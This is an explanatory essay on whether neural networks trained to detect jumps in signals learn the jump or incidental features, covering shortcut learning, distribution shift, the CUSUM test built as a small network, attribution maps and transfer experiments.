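# Whether neural networks learn the dominant feature of a signal and recognise it in unfamiliar signals

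## What does it mean to say that a network learns a signal's dominant feature?

A signal is an ordered series of measurements, such as the temperature of a room minute by minute, the voltage from a heart monitor, or the brightness of the pixels along one row of a photograph. Engineers and scientists often need to know whether a signal contains a particular event. One of the simplest events is a jump, an abrupt and lasting change in level, such as an edge in an image. Statisticians call this kind of search change-point detection, and they have traditionally designed a separate detector for each kind of change and each kind of noise. A newer approach is to train a neural network to detect changes from labelled examples.

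The hypothesis is that a network trained on signals whose dominant feature is a jump learns the jump itself, and will therefore recognise jumps in very different signals. The alternative is that the network learns something else that accompanied the jumps in training.

### Training a detector

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To detect jumps, it takes a signal's readings as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1, where a score above one half counts as "jump". The person training the network supplies signals labelled 1 for a jump and 0 for none, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the mismatch between scores and labels. The weights then stay fixed, and a test on new signals measures how often the network is right. *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (Li, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2022) uses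 this method on signals of 100 readings. Its training sets held between 100 and 1,000 signals, half of them with a jump, and its test sets held 30,000.

Only the labels indicate the jump, so any other property that separated the two groups of training signals equally well would reduce the mismatch by as much. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) is motivated by the question of why training should settle on the intended structure rather than a false one.

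A simple model of a signal makes the alternatives precise. Write the reading at position i as

x_i = b_i + h·1[i > τ] + e_i

Here b_i is the background, the level the signal would have without a jump or noise. The expression 1[i > τ] equals 0 up to position τ and 1 after it, so the middle term adds the height h to every reading after τ. The last term, e_i, is noise. A signal has a jump when h is not zero. In the basic case that Li and colleagues study, the background is constant and the noise at each position is an independent draw from a normal distribution.

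We assume that the background b changes by much less than h from one reading to the next, because otherwise it could climb by h between two readings and look the same as a jump. Under this assumption, a ramp is part of the background, while a spike of one reading is noise, since the level returns to where it was. A very steep ramp is a borderline case, and whether it counts as background or as a jump depends partly on how often the instrument takes a reading.

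A signal class is a family of signals that share a defining property. Here, the class is all signals with h ≠ 0. A feature is any property of the input that a network's output can depend on. The dominant feature is the property that defines the class. All other features are incidental, such as the shape of the background, the type of noise, the overall scale, or a tendency for jumps to fall near the middle.

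### Three senses of "dominant"

In ordinary speech, a dominant feature could also be the one that best predicts the label, the one that is easiest to learn, or the one a person notices first. These may be different features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates the first two. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. The paper defines it as the probability that the feature's value z has the same sign as the label y, which is either −1 or +1. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The paper describes it as whatever makes a network use a feature more than the statistics alone would justify.

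That wording defines availability partly by its effect, so Hermann and colleagues also tie it to two quantities that an experimenter can set in advance. The first, amplification, is the factor by which they scale up a feature in the input. The second, nesting, is the number of nonlinear transformations they apply to a feature before it enters the input. A network must in effect undo these transformations to recover the feature.

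A made-up data set shows how much the three senses can differ. It has 1,000 signals of 100 readings each, 500 with a jump and 500 without. Every jump has height 1, is equally likely to go up or down, and occurs at a random position, in noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two sensors recorded the signals, and one adds 10 to every reading. That sensor happened to record 450 of the signals with a jump and 50 of those without. Half the signals in each group also contain a slow wave with an amplitude of 5.

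The jump is the most predictive feature, because the labels are defined by it. The sensor's offset gives the right label for 900 signals in 1,000, and the wave does no better than chance. But the offset is by far the most available feature. It is ten times the size of the jump, and a plain average of the readings reveals it, whereas no fixed weighted sum of the readings can rise for every jump when half of the jumps go down. A person looking at plots would notice the wave first, because plotting software usually fits the vertical axis to each signal, which hides the offset and makes the wave fill the plot.

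The hypothesis concerns the defining property, which is also the most predictive one as long as the labels are accurate. If "dominant" meant most available, the hypothesis would be close to the tautology that networks learn what is easy for them to learn. The human sense of "dominant" is a poor guide to what a network has learned. Hermann and colleagues recall older findings on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that people classify solid objects by shape, while the convolutional networks of that period classified mainly by texture. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat with wrinkled skin for something closer to an elephant.

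Something similar happens with signals. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) added a simple telltale point to training series, left the test series unchanged and retrained a standard network. The change clearly affected the results on at least 24 of 40 data sets.

An experimenter can set a feature's amplification and predictivity independently, but availability measured in a trained network tends to reflect both. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely an incidental label tracked the true one and found that the incidental label's measured availability rose with the correlation.

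Design choices also determine which features are present in the signals the network receives. Li and colleagues rescale every signal to run from 0 to 1 before giving it to the network. In the made-up data set, this step would remove the sensor's offset, so success on signals with a new offset would be due to the rescaling rather than to learning.

### Three claims in one

The statement that a network has learned the jump bundles together three claims:

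1. Dependence: if one removes the jump from a signal and keeps the same background and noise, the output changes from "jump" to "no jump".
2. Indifference to the background: if one keeps the jump and replaces the background with another, the output stays the same.
3. Transfer: the network still detects jumps, without retraining, in signals whose background, noise, jump height or sampling rate differs from the training signals.

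Each of these conditions can hold without the others. A network that outputs "jump" only when a signal has both a jump and the sensor's offset satisfies dependence on every signal from that sensor. It fails indifference, because subtracting 10 from the readings stops it from outputting "jump". A network that responds to any lasting change in level larger than 0.8, whatever the background, satisfies dependence and indifference on the training signals but misses every jump of height 0.5 in a new source.

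A network can also succeed on new signals for the wrong reason. If the new signals have unfamiliar backgrounds but come from the same two sensors, which behave as before, a network that relies only on the offset will still be right nine times in ten. Detection on new signals is therefore evidence that the network depends on the dominant feature only when those signals don't share the training data's incidental features.

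A network may not become indifferent to the background even when the background, like the wave in the example, carries no information about the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks learn features uncorrelated with the label and fail to generalise as a result. It also reports that training a network to copy the internal representations of another network that did generalise was not enough to make the first one generalise too.

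### What test accuracy can show

Researchers usually conclude that a network has learned its task when it is highly accurate on test signals from the same source as the training signals. In the made-up data set, a network that ignores the jump and relies only on the offset scores 90 per cent. A network that reports a jump only when a signal has both the jump and the offset detects 450 of the 500 jumps and raises no false alarms, so it scores 95 per cent. On signals from a source without the offset, both networks would miss every jump.

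A score near 100 per cent would be more informative, because 100 of the 1,000 signals contradict the offset rule. It would rule out exclusive reliance on the offset and so support dependence. But this inference works only because the example lists every incidental feature and how predictive each one is, and real data rarely come with such a list. If the offset had accompanied every jump and appeared nowhere else, even a perfect score would not have ruled out exclusive reliance on it. High accuracy on similar data is therefore weak evidence of dependence and almost no evidence of indifference or transfer, since the test never varies what those claims are about.

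*SignalNet* (2021), which describes a network that breaks a signal into sine waves, warns of "distributional learning", in which a network with enough labelled data can score well while using very little information from its input, as long as the distribution of the data stays constant. An estimator will look competent if it returns typical answers as often as they occur in the data.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, state this limit mathematically for a related task, predicting a number rather than a class. Suppose two candidate functions differ by a root-mean-square amount ε over the range of the training data, and an observer has n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. No test on those data can have a probability of being right above Φ(√n·ε/2σ) under both candidates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε a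 hundredth of σ and 400 measurements, the maximum is about 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. With 40,000 measurements it rises to 84 per cent. More data from the same range helps only to the extent that the candidates differ there, and outside that range they may differ without bound.

### What changes and what stays

Signals are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. The second term is vague unless one specifies what has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition in which the inputs and labels keep their types but their joint distribution changes. The aim is a small expected error under the new distribution after training only on the old one. The survey distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change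 but the probability of each label given the input does not, from concept shift, in which that probability changes too.

A new background shape or a different range of jump heights is, to a good approximation, covariate shift. If a new user wants to count only jumps above height 2, that is concept shift, and no detector could adapt to it without information about the new requirement. A change in noise level falls between the two. A rise of 1 that lasts for the final three readings is almost certainly a jump when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but may well be chance when the standard deviation is 1. Because the right answer for the same readings depends on the noise level, a detector that was ideal for the old noise is no longer ideal for the new.

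A third term, semantic shift, has two meanings. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a change in the relationship between input and label, much like concept shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses it for the appearance of new categories. For a jump detector, a new category might be signals whose variance changes while their level does not.

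*OoD-Bench* (2021) draws a different distinction, between diversity shift and correlation shift. Diversity shift introduces features that were absent from training, such as a new background shape. Correlation shift keeps the same features but changes how they correlate with the label, as when the sensor with the offset starts to record both groups equally often. Most of the existing data sets it examined showed mainly one kind of shift, and most methods did not do equally well on both, so a network's success under a new background is poor evidence of how it will do when an old correlation breaks.

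Much of the literature labelled "out-of-distribution" concerns a separate task, flagging unfamiliar inputs. If a network can transfer what it has learned, it should answer "jump" when a signal from a new sensor contains one. A flagging system should raise an alarm for any signal from that sensor, with or without a jump. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls these "fundamentally different goals" and points out that they conflict, since designers deliberately make networks insensitive to the same changes that a flagging system must detect.

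Researchers disagree about how far transfer should reach. Some hold that a network should cope with every covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some shifts make the task itself ill-posed, with a continuum between harmless corruption and damage that leaves no right answer. Jumps support this objection. If an instrument takes readings so rarely that a gradual ramp fits between two of them, the record no longer shows whether the level jumped, so a network's failure to tell should not count against it.

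### Why jumps make a good test

When the feature is a jump, the formula defines it exactly, and a computer can generate as many signals as anyone wants, including pairs that share every value of b and e and differ only in h. We can then measure directly which differences affect a network's output. This is harder with photographs, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a cat a cat, or produce the same photograph with only the cat's shape removed.

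In simple cases theory also supplies the best detector. For a constant background and independent normal noise, the likelihood-ratio test for a jump at a given position compares the mean before it with the mean after it, and the CUSUM statistic is the largest such difference, suitably scaled, over all positions. A match between a trained network and the optimal test is much stronger evidence about what the network has learned than an accuracy figure. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) found such a match in the search for gravitational waves in the timing of pulsars, stars that emit regular radio pulses. With the signal and noise completely specified, the trained classifiers performed identically to the optimal test, and the linear classifier had the weights that the theory of optimal tests prescribes.

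The advantage shrinks as signals become more realistic. When the background wanders in unknown ways or the noise has no known distribution, there may be no agreed best detector to compare the network with. The guarantees that Li and colleagues prove for trained networks assume that training and test signals come from the same distribution, so transfer to other kinds of signal has to be tested by experiment.

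## What would a network that had learned to detect jumps compute, and how could one check?

If the background is constant and the noise is independent and normally distributed, a few lines of algebra give a formula for the best way to look for a jump at a given position. One can then compare a trained network with this formula.

### The CUSUM statistic

Suppose a signal has n readings, the noise is normal with a known standard deviation σ, and we want to know whether the level changed after reading t. The log-probability of the readings is a constant minus the sum of their squared distances from the assumed level, divided by 2σ². The best-fitting level without a jump is the mean m of all the readings, while the best-fitting levels with a jump are the mean m₁ of the first t readings and the mean m₂ of the rest. Two levels always fit at least as well as one, so we need to measure how much better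 they fit.

The sum of squares around m exceeds the sum of squares around the two separate means by t(m₁ − m)² + (n − t)(m₂ − m)². Because m is the weighted average of m₁ and m₂, the distance from m₁ to m is (n − t)/n times the gap between m₁ and m₂, and the distance from m₂ to m is t/n times that gap. After substitution, the improvement in fit comes to t(n − t)/n · (m₂ − m₁)². Its square root is the CUSUM statistic for position t:

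C_t = √(t(n − t)/n) · |m₂ − m₁|

The likelihood-ratio statistic for a jump at t is then C_t²/σ² (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022, *Detecting A Single Change-point*). The factor in front of the difference depends on how many readings go into each mean. In a signal of 100 readings, it is 5 at the midpoint and 2.2 after the fifth reading, so a jump that close to either end has to be more than twice as high to give the same evidence.

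In practice t is unknown, so the usual test takes the largest C_t over all positions. This requires a threshold higher than 2σ, because in a flat signal any one C_t exceeds 2σ about 5 per cent of the time, and 100 readings offer 99 positions at which this can happen. Li and colleagues prove that for a flat signal with σ = 1, the largest value exceeds √(2 log(n/ε)) with probability at most ε. For 100 readings and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 3.9. A second bound in the paper guarantees that the test misses at most 5 per cent of jumps higher than about 1.6 at the midpoint, or higher than about 3.6 after the fifth reading. It gives no such guarantee for lower jumps, so a network that misses small jumps near the ends of a signal may still be working correctly.

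### The same test as a small network

Each C_t is the absolute value of a weighted sum of the readings. The first t readings have the weight −√((n − t)/(tn)) and the others have the weight √(t/((n − t)n)). For eight readings and t = 4, the first four weights are −0.35 and the last four are +0.35. The weights add up to zero, so adding a constant to the whole signal does not change the sum. Their squares add up to one, so the noise in every sum has the same standard deviation as the noise in a single reading.

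A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues use two such units for each position t. One outputs a positive number when the level rises enough to push the weighted sum above a threshold λ, and the other when the level falls enough. The final layer adds up all 2n − 2 outputs (198 for 100 readings) and outputs "jump" if the total is above zero. No unit can output a negative number, so the total is positive exactly when at least one C_t exceeds λ. The network therefore gives the same result as the CUSUM test on every input.

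For the signal 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and λ = 1, the values of C_t for t = 1 to 7 are 0.53, 0.82, 1.10, 1.41, 1.10, 0.82 and 0.53. Three of the 14 units have positive outputs, of about 0.10, 0.41 and 0.10, and the answer is "jump".

Neighbouring positions give very similar sums, so most of the 198 units are redundant. A smaller version in the same paper keeps only the positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 readings from either end, which takes 24 units. Wherever the jump is, one of these positions is close enough that its noise-free CUSUM value is at least 58 per cent of the value at the true position. The error bound is weaker as a result, but Li and colleagues describe the error rate as essentially the same.

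This result shows that such weights exist, but training may produce others. Li and colleagues also prove that the network with the fewest errors on enough labelled signals will do about as well as CUSUM on new signals from the same source. For the network with 198 units, this takes far more than n² log n signals (about 46,000), although they needed far fewer in their experiments. The theorem only concerns error rates, and two networks can make equally few errors on signals from one source while computing different things.

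The architecture does not determine which test the network computes either. Li and colleagues show that a network of the same size can represent the likelihood-ratio test for a change in slope, or for a change in mean under correlated noise. To find the weights, one transforms the readings so that the noise becomes independent, takes the shape of the change sought, and removes the part that the background could explain. The remainder gives the weights. A network with the same 2n − 2 hidden units could also report a jump whenever two neighbouring readings differ by more than λ, if each pair of units had weights −1 and +1 on two neighbouring readings and 0 elsewhere.

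### More kinds of change

In *A convolutional framework for detecting event-driven dynamics in energy price series*, Xu and Fryzlewicz (2026) extend the argument to several other kinds of change and to convolutional networks, which slide short sets of weights, called filters, along the signal. Their network has parallel branches with filters of different lengths, and it keeps each filter's largest response and the sum of its responses.

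Some classical statistics fit this design exactly. For the range, one output carries the readings and another their negatives, and the sum of the two maxima is the highest reading minus the lowest. For the largest rise from any reading to a later one, the network needs one filter for each possible gap between the two. A test for a change in slope also fits exactly, with filters that span the whole window. Two other statistics involve squares or products of readings, which ReLU units can only approximate because their outputs consist of straight pieces. One is realised volatility, the sum of the squared steps between readings. The other measures autoregressive explosiveness, the tendency of a price to move further from zero the further away it already is. Xu and Fryzlewicz prove that a network can approximate both arbitrarily closely if the readings stay within fixed bounds, and that the necessary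 depth grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

They then compared a trained combination of three of these statistics with the best single one, on simulated windows of 40 readings. With 1,000 training windows, the combination had an error rate of 1.2 per cent for changes in slope, and the best single statistic had 2.4 per cent. The rates were 1.0 and 1.9 per cent for changes in volatility, 6.8 and 7.0 per cent for explosive growth, and 5.2 and 6.0 per cent when the three kinds of change were mixed. But the researchers had built the three statistics into the network by hand, and training only set the weights for combining them. So the simulation shows that combining good statistics helps, but not that training would find them.

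In their application to six daily series of energy prices, training did set the filters. The networks had to distinguish windows that overlapped with a historical event, such as a hurricane, a war or a financial crisis, from windows that didn't. They were right 82 per cent of the time on average, against 51 per cent for logistic regression. It is much harder to say what they learned, because no formula defines an "event" in a price series. The researchers had also dropped events during which the price range was less than a fifth of the average price, so the label depends partly on the price range.

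Another network, which separated geopolitical events from supply and financial ones, was right only 53 per cent of the time. When Xu and Fryzlewicz applied the fitted system to windows from February to July 2026, it classed the winter spike in natural gas prices as "weather". The spike coincided with a winter storm, but the network's only input was the price, so it could only have responded to the spike's shape. Past weather events often contain short, sharp spikes. Xu and Fryzlewicz say that the results on these unlabelled windows do not measure accuracy.

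### A step, a ramp and a spike

A formula can describe a jump, but the training signals may not determine which rule the network should learn. The following example uses eight noise-free readings and four rules that a network could represent. The last rule is a CUSUM test that allows the background to be any straight line. It is built with the recipe for removing the part of a signal that the background explains.

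| Signal | Largest CUSUM | Largest difference between neighbours | Range | Largest CUSUM with a straight line removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Ramp: 0, 0.25, 0.5, ..., 1.75 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Spike: 1 at the fourth reading, 0 elsewhere | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

All four numbers are 0 for a flat signal and clearly positive for the step. If the training set contains only steps and flat signals, each rule can get every label right with a suitable threshold. But CUSUM cannot distinguish the ramp from the step, and the difference between neighbours cannot distinguish the spike from the step. Only signals that the rules classify differently can show which rule the labels follow. More steps and flat signals of the same kind would not help, since all four rules would get those right too.

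Noise removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose the signals have 100 readings, the jumps have height 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a flat signal, the difference between two neighbours exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time, so it's almost certain to do so at least once among the 99 pairs. A network that relied on neighbouring differences would therefore do badly in training. CUSUM reduces the noise by averaging, and a jump at the midpoint produces a value ten times the standard deviation of the noise. A high score on noisy signals is therefore good evidence that the network isn't using the neighbour rule. It isn't evidence of how the network treats ramps, because the training signals contain no ramps, with or without noise.

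If a ramp is part of the background, as we assumed at the start, then plain CUSUM is not strictly a jump detector, because it detects changes in the mean and a ramp changes the mean. The rule in the last column is closer to the definition but less sensitive. A straight line already fits a step fairly well, so removing the line removes about half of the evidence for the jump. This rule also barely separates the step from the spike when there are only eight readings, but it separates them clearly in longer signals. With 100 readings and the event in the middle, the step scores 2.5 and the spike 0.2.

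An engineer who wants to know whether a tank is fuller than it was an hour ago may accept a detector that reports ramps, but someone looking for a broken sensor probably won't. The training labels have to reflect this choice, which they can't do if every example is a step or flat.

Spikes can also produce high CUSUM scores. A spike of height 4 at the fourth of eight readings scores 1.41, as much as the step does. A spike of height 1 at the first reading scores 0.94. No rule could do better in that case, because a spike at the first reading is identical to a downward jump right after it.

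### Tests for a trained network

These differences between the rules suggest experiments. Each experiment changes one thing about a signal that the network classifies correctly and checks whether the network's answer changes as one of the rules predicts. The next table gives the rules' predictions for a noise-free signal of 100 readings with a jump of height 1 after reading 50. The thresholds are 2.5 for CUSUM and 0.5 for the difference between neighbours, each halfway between the rule's values for a flat signal and for the signal with the jump. The slow wave has an amplitude of 5 and completes one cycle over the signal.

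| Signal | Largest CUSUM | Answer | Largest difference between neighbours | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original jump | 5.0 | jump | 1.0 | jump |
| Jump removed | 0 | no jump | 0 | no jump |
| Jump kept, slow wave added | 27.0 | jump | 0.7 | jump |
| Jump removed, slow wave added | 31.8 | jump | 0.3 | no jump |
| Jump lowered to 0.4 | 2.0 | no jump | 0.4 | no jump |
| Jump moved to just after reading 5 | 2.2 | no jump | 1.0 | jump |
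| Jump widened into a ramp of ten equal steps | 4.8 | jump | 0.1 | no jump |
| Jump replaced by a spike of height 1 at reading 50 | 0.1 | no jump | 1.0 | jump |
| 10 added to every reading | 5.0 | jump | 1.0 | jump |

The two rows with the wave show why each new background should be tested both with and without the jump. When the wave is added and the jump kept, both rules still output "jump", and a researcher might conclude that the background affects neither. But when the jump is removed, CUSUM still outputs "jump", with an even higher score, which shows that it was responding to the wave in both cases.

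An experimenter can remove only the jump by subtracting its height from every reading after it, which leaves the noise unchanged. This is easy with simulated signals, because the experimenter knows the jump's height and position. With a real recording, the experimenter has to estimate both, and errors in the estimates leave a small jump or a spike behind. Research on images includes similar tests, in which experimenters set two cues against each other or suppress one.

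Varying a property gradually is more informative than testing a single value. As the jump widens into a ramp, the neighbour rule stops detecting a jump by the time the rise takes three steps. The CUSUM rule, at this threshold, still detects one when the rise takes up the whole signal. The width at which a trained network stops detecting a jump shows how close it is to each rule. One can also gradually reduce the jump's height at several positions. A network that computes something like CUSUM needs a higher jump near the ends, while one that compares neighbours needs the same height everywhere.

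If a program first rescales each signal to run from 0 to 1, as Li and colleagues do, adding 10 to every reading or doubling them all tests nothing, because the network's input stays the same. Rescaling can also cause failures. Adding a spike of height 10 to a signal with a jump of height 1 makes the rescaling shrink the jump to a tenth of its height, and the network may then miss the jump even if the spike itself would not have affected its output. Without noise, rescaling turns every straight upward ramp into the same line from 0 to 1, however steep it was.

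The offset test is important when signals aren't rescaled. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, every signal starts at level 0, with or without a jump. On such data, the ideal detector can check whether the later readings are close to 0, without comparing them with the earlier ones. A network that had learned this would classify any flat signal at level 10 as having a jump. Their rescaling rules this out, but someone who used their training data without rescaling it could easily end up with such a network.

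A few trained networks may also not be representative. *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks* (2024) trained many convolutional networks, from different random starting weights, to identify phases in a physical model without disorder. Only a handful learned features that still worked when the model contained disorder. Testing a single jump detector therefore shows what that detector computes, but finding out what the training data tend to produce requires training and testing several.

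### Comparing outputs and weights with an ideal test

A yes-or-no answer throws away most of what a network outputs. Training with the usual loss function, cross-entropy, also determines what the score itself should be, and this allows a more precise comparison. Take a particular signal x that occurs with probability p₁ among the training signals with a jump and p₀ among those without, and suppose the two groups are equally large. If the network outputs the score f for this signal, its contribution to the loss is proportional to

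−p₁ ln f − p₀ ln(1 − f)

This is smallest when p₁/f = p₀/(1 − f), or f/(1 − f) = p₁/p₀. Networks usually compute a number z that can take any real value, then convert it to a value between 0 and 1 with f = 1/(1 + e^−z). For the ideal network, z is therefore ln(p₁/p₀). Statisticians call p₁/p₀ a Bayes factor.

The ideal score differs slightly from the CUSUM statistic because p₁ averages over the positions and heights of the jumps in the training set, whereas CUSUM takes the maximum over positions and weights them all equally. If most training jumps lie near the middle, an ideal network gives less weight to apparent jumps near the ends. A plot of z against the largest CUSUM should therefore show a rising band rather than a perfect line. For a network that had learned the neighbour rule, z would be much less closely related to the largest CUSUM and would instead correlate with the largest difference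 between neighbouring values.

*Opening the Black Box*, the study of pulsar timing, made this kind of comparison using simulations of 50 pulsars in a simplified two-dimensional universe. The networks received 1,275 correlations between the pulsars' timings and had to decide whether gravitational waves arrived equally from all directions or more strongly from some. They trained on 50,000 simulations of each case. When the researchers fixed the strength and pattern of the uneven waves in advance, the networks' raw scores increased linearly with the exact log Bayes factor.

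The weights of the simplest network, a single weighted sum of the correlations, could also be compared with theory. For weak signals, theory predicts that the ideal weight for two pulsars at angles φ₁ and φ₂ is proportional to cos(φ₁ + φ₂ + π/4), up to its sign. Apart from their overall size, the learned weights followed this curve, with about as much scatter as one would expect from a limited number of simulations. This is strong evidence about what the network computes, because the training procedure did not include the cosine and a shortcut would be unlikely to reproduce it across more than a thousand weights.

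The same check would work for jumps if they always went up, always came after reading 50, and started from a level that varied widely. The ideal weights would then be the same negative number for each of the first 50 readings and the same positive number for each of the rest. If the network had learned these weights, a plot of them would look like a step. If the plot instead showed two sharp peaks of opposite sign at readings 50 and 51, the network would be comparing just those two neighbouring readings.

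This comparison doesn't work for realistic jump detection, however. In the pulsar study's second experiment, the strength and direction of the uneven waves varied at random. The average correlations were then the same in both cases, the best weights for a single weighted sum were all zero, and the simplest network did no better than chance. Jumps that go up as often as down cause the same problem, because they cancel out in the average signal. A network needs at least one hidden layer to detect them, and its weights are then no longer unique. One can reorder the hidden units, or double a unit's weights and threshold and halve its contribution to the output, without changing any answer. The 24-unit and 198-unit versions of CUSUM behave almost identically, although their weights are very different. A trained jump detector may therefore compute something very close to CUSUM without containing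 the CUSUM weights.

The network's outputs can still be compared with the exact Bayes factor. In the second experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units matched the exact Bayes factor's detection performance. Its raw score followed the log Bayes factor up to about 2 and was too low above that. The researchers suspect that more training data or a larger network would fix this.

The test simulations came from the same generator as the training simulations, so even a perfect match shows only that the network computes the ideal function for that generator. The ideal function would be different for different noise.

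### What attribution maps can mislead about

Attribution methods, also called saliency methods, are meant to show which readings a network used. For a single input, they give each reading or pixel a number meant to measure its importance for the output, and they usually display the numbers as a heat map. A map that is brightest at the jump suggests that the network has learned the jump, but doesn't prove it.

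An attribution map can be faintest at the jump even when the network computes the exact CUSUM test. A simple attribution method measures how much the output changes when each reading is changed slightly. Take the exact CUSUM network with eight inputs, λ = 1 and a step from 0 to 1 after reading 4. Per unit of change in a reading, the total that the final layer computes changes by 0.35 for each of the two readings next to the jump and by 1.08 for each of the other six. This is because the units for t = 3, 4 and 5 are all active but don't all place readings 4 and 5 on the same side of the jump, so their effects partly cancel. A network that compares neighbours would produce two bright spots at the jump, so anyone who relied on the maps would prefer it, even though it fails in noise.

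Maps can also look sensible whatever the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the training data, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In a second version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

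The networks from the first version relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. It was 92 per cent on new pictures with the same link between watermark and animal, but 79 per cent on new pictures where the watermark was equally common on dogs and cats. For networks trained with the balanced watermark, it was about 89 per cent on both sets.

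The maps hardly reflected this difference. The researchers calculated how much of the importance five popular attribution methods assigned to the watermarked area. More than 45 per cent of the variation in this measure was explained by whether the test picture had a watermark, and at most 3 per cent by whether the watermark had been linked to the animal in training. Even networks trained on pictures without watermarks produced maps in which the watermark stood out. The maps also resembled the output of a standard edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network.

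This is a particular worry for jumps, because a jump is an edge. The one-dimensional version of that filter subtracts twice each reading from the sum of its two neighbours. Applied to the step from 0 to 1, it gives 1 at reading 4, −1 at reading 5 and 0 at the remaining readings, excluding the two ends. If attribution methods behave on signals as they did on photographs, they will highlight the jump for almost any network, including one that relies on something else. Clark and colleagues studied only images, with the methods at their default settings, so this remains an extrapolation.

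How the data encode a signal can also matter. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark received much less importance when small numbers stood for bright pixels instead of large ones. Some attribution methods multiply the effect of each reading by its value, so a reading of 0 gets no importance, whatever the network does with it. For a step from 0 to 1, such a method puts all the importance after the jump. If the signal is inverted, so that it steps from 1 to 0, the method puts all the importance before the jump, although CUSUM treats both signals the same way.

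Background readings can also be important to a network that isn't using a shortcut. When a slow wave runs through a signal, a good detector has to use readings far from the jump to estimate the wave and subtract it. Clark and colleagues call such inputs suppressors. Suppressors carry no information about the label on their own, but the best possible detector needs them to remove interference from the inputs that do.

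Heat maps may be more useful for comparing networks. *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks*, a study of phases in a physical model, used them together with an analysis of the networks' internal representations to look for differences between networks that coped with disorder and those that didn't. The aim was to warn users of failure without needing labelled data from the new conditions. Such indirect evidence is less necessary for jump detectors, because anyone can generate unlimited labelled signals to test them. A suspicious patch on a map is best treated as a suggestion for which part of the signal to change next.

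## Do trained jump detectors work on signals unlike their training data?

No published paper seems to state the hypothesis explicitly and test it on jumps. The closest is a remark in the appendix to the change-point study by Li and colleagues, who trained networks on signals with one kind of noise, tested them on signals with other kinds, and concluded that the networks had probably "learned features related to the change-point rather than any distributional specific artefacts". Other experiments with jump detectors had practical aims, such as keeping a flow simulation stable, so they provide less direct evidence about the hypothesis. How much any of these experiments can show depends on what changed between training and testing.

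### The same jumps in different noise

In this study's training signals, the jump can come almost anywhere, and Li and colleagues made jumps near the ends higher because they are harder to detect. For a jump after reading τ in a signal of n readings, they computed

b = √(8n·ln(20n) / (τ(n − τ)))

and drew the height at random between 0.5b and 1.5b, up or down. With 100 readings and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the heights run from 0.8 to 2.3 at the midpoint and from 1.8 to 5.4 after the fifth reading. The formula cancels the position factor in the CUSUM statistic, so without noise every training jump scores between 3.9 and 11.7, wherever it is.

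The test jumps had a wider range, from 0.25b to 1.75b, so a third of them were lower or higher than any in training. This is a mild departure from the training data. The higher jumps are easier to detect than those in training, but the lower ones score below 3.9, the threshold that keeps false alarms under 5 per cent, so even a very good detector would miss many of them.

A change of noise is a more serious test. The study used four kinds:

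- independent normal noise
- correlated noise, in which each value is 0.7 times the previous one plus a new normal draw
- noise in which this factor varies at random between 0 and 1 from one reading to the next
- independent noise from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values

In the main experiments, the training and test signals had the same kind of noise, so the results show what networks can learn but not whether they work on unfamiliar signals. The baseline was a CUSUM test with a threshold tuned on the training signals. Networks with one hidden layer had about the same error rate as CUSUM in independent normal noise and a lower one in the other three kinds of noise.

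To test transfer, Li and colleagues trained networks only on independent normal noise and tested them on all four kinds of noise. They report that the networks still worked well, about as well as networks trained on the new noise. This held for four designs: one hidden layer of 24 or 198 units, and five or ten layers of 24 units each. The paper plots the results as curves and does not state the error rates.

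Transfer to correlated noise seems plausible, although such noise could cause errors because it drifts, so averaging 50 readings removes much less of it than of independent noise. For a jump of height h at the midpoint, with the factor of 0.7, the CUSUM comparison gives an expected value of about 1.6h standard deviations, and the best possible test for this noise gives 1.8h. A network that had learned something like CUSUM would therefore have nearly the right weights for the new noise.

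But its threshold would be too low. When the noise is correlated, the weighted sum at the midpoint of a flat signal has a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 1. It exceeds 3.9 in 22 per cent of flat signals, against about one in 10,000 when the noise is independent. Rescaling each signal to run from 0 to 1 corrects only part of this, because the correlation widens the range of the readings by at most about 40 per cent.

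No detector can do nearly as well in this noise as in independent noise, where the same jump gives 5h. It is therefore fair to compare a detector with networks trained on the new noise, but one that matches them may still have a high error rate.

Noise with longer memory could be harder still. In their contribution to the published discussion of the study, Yongmiao Hong, Oliver Linton, Jiajing Sun and Meiting Zhu (2023) ask how the method would perform on financial series and on noise with long-range dependence. With a factor of 0.7, the correlation between readings ten steps apart is only 0.03. Noise whose correlations persist across the whole signal can settle at one level and then at another, which resembles a jump much more closely.

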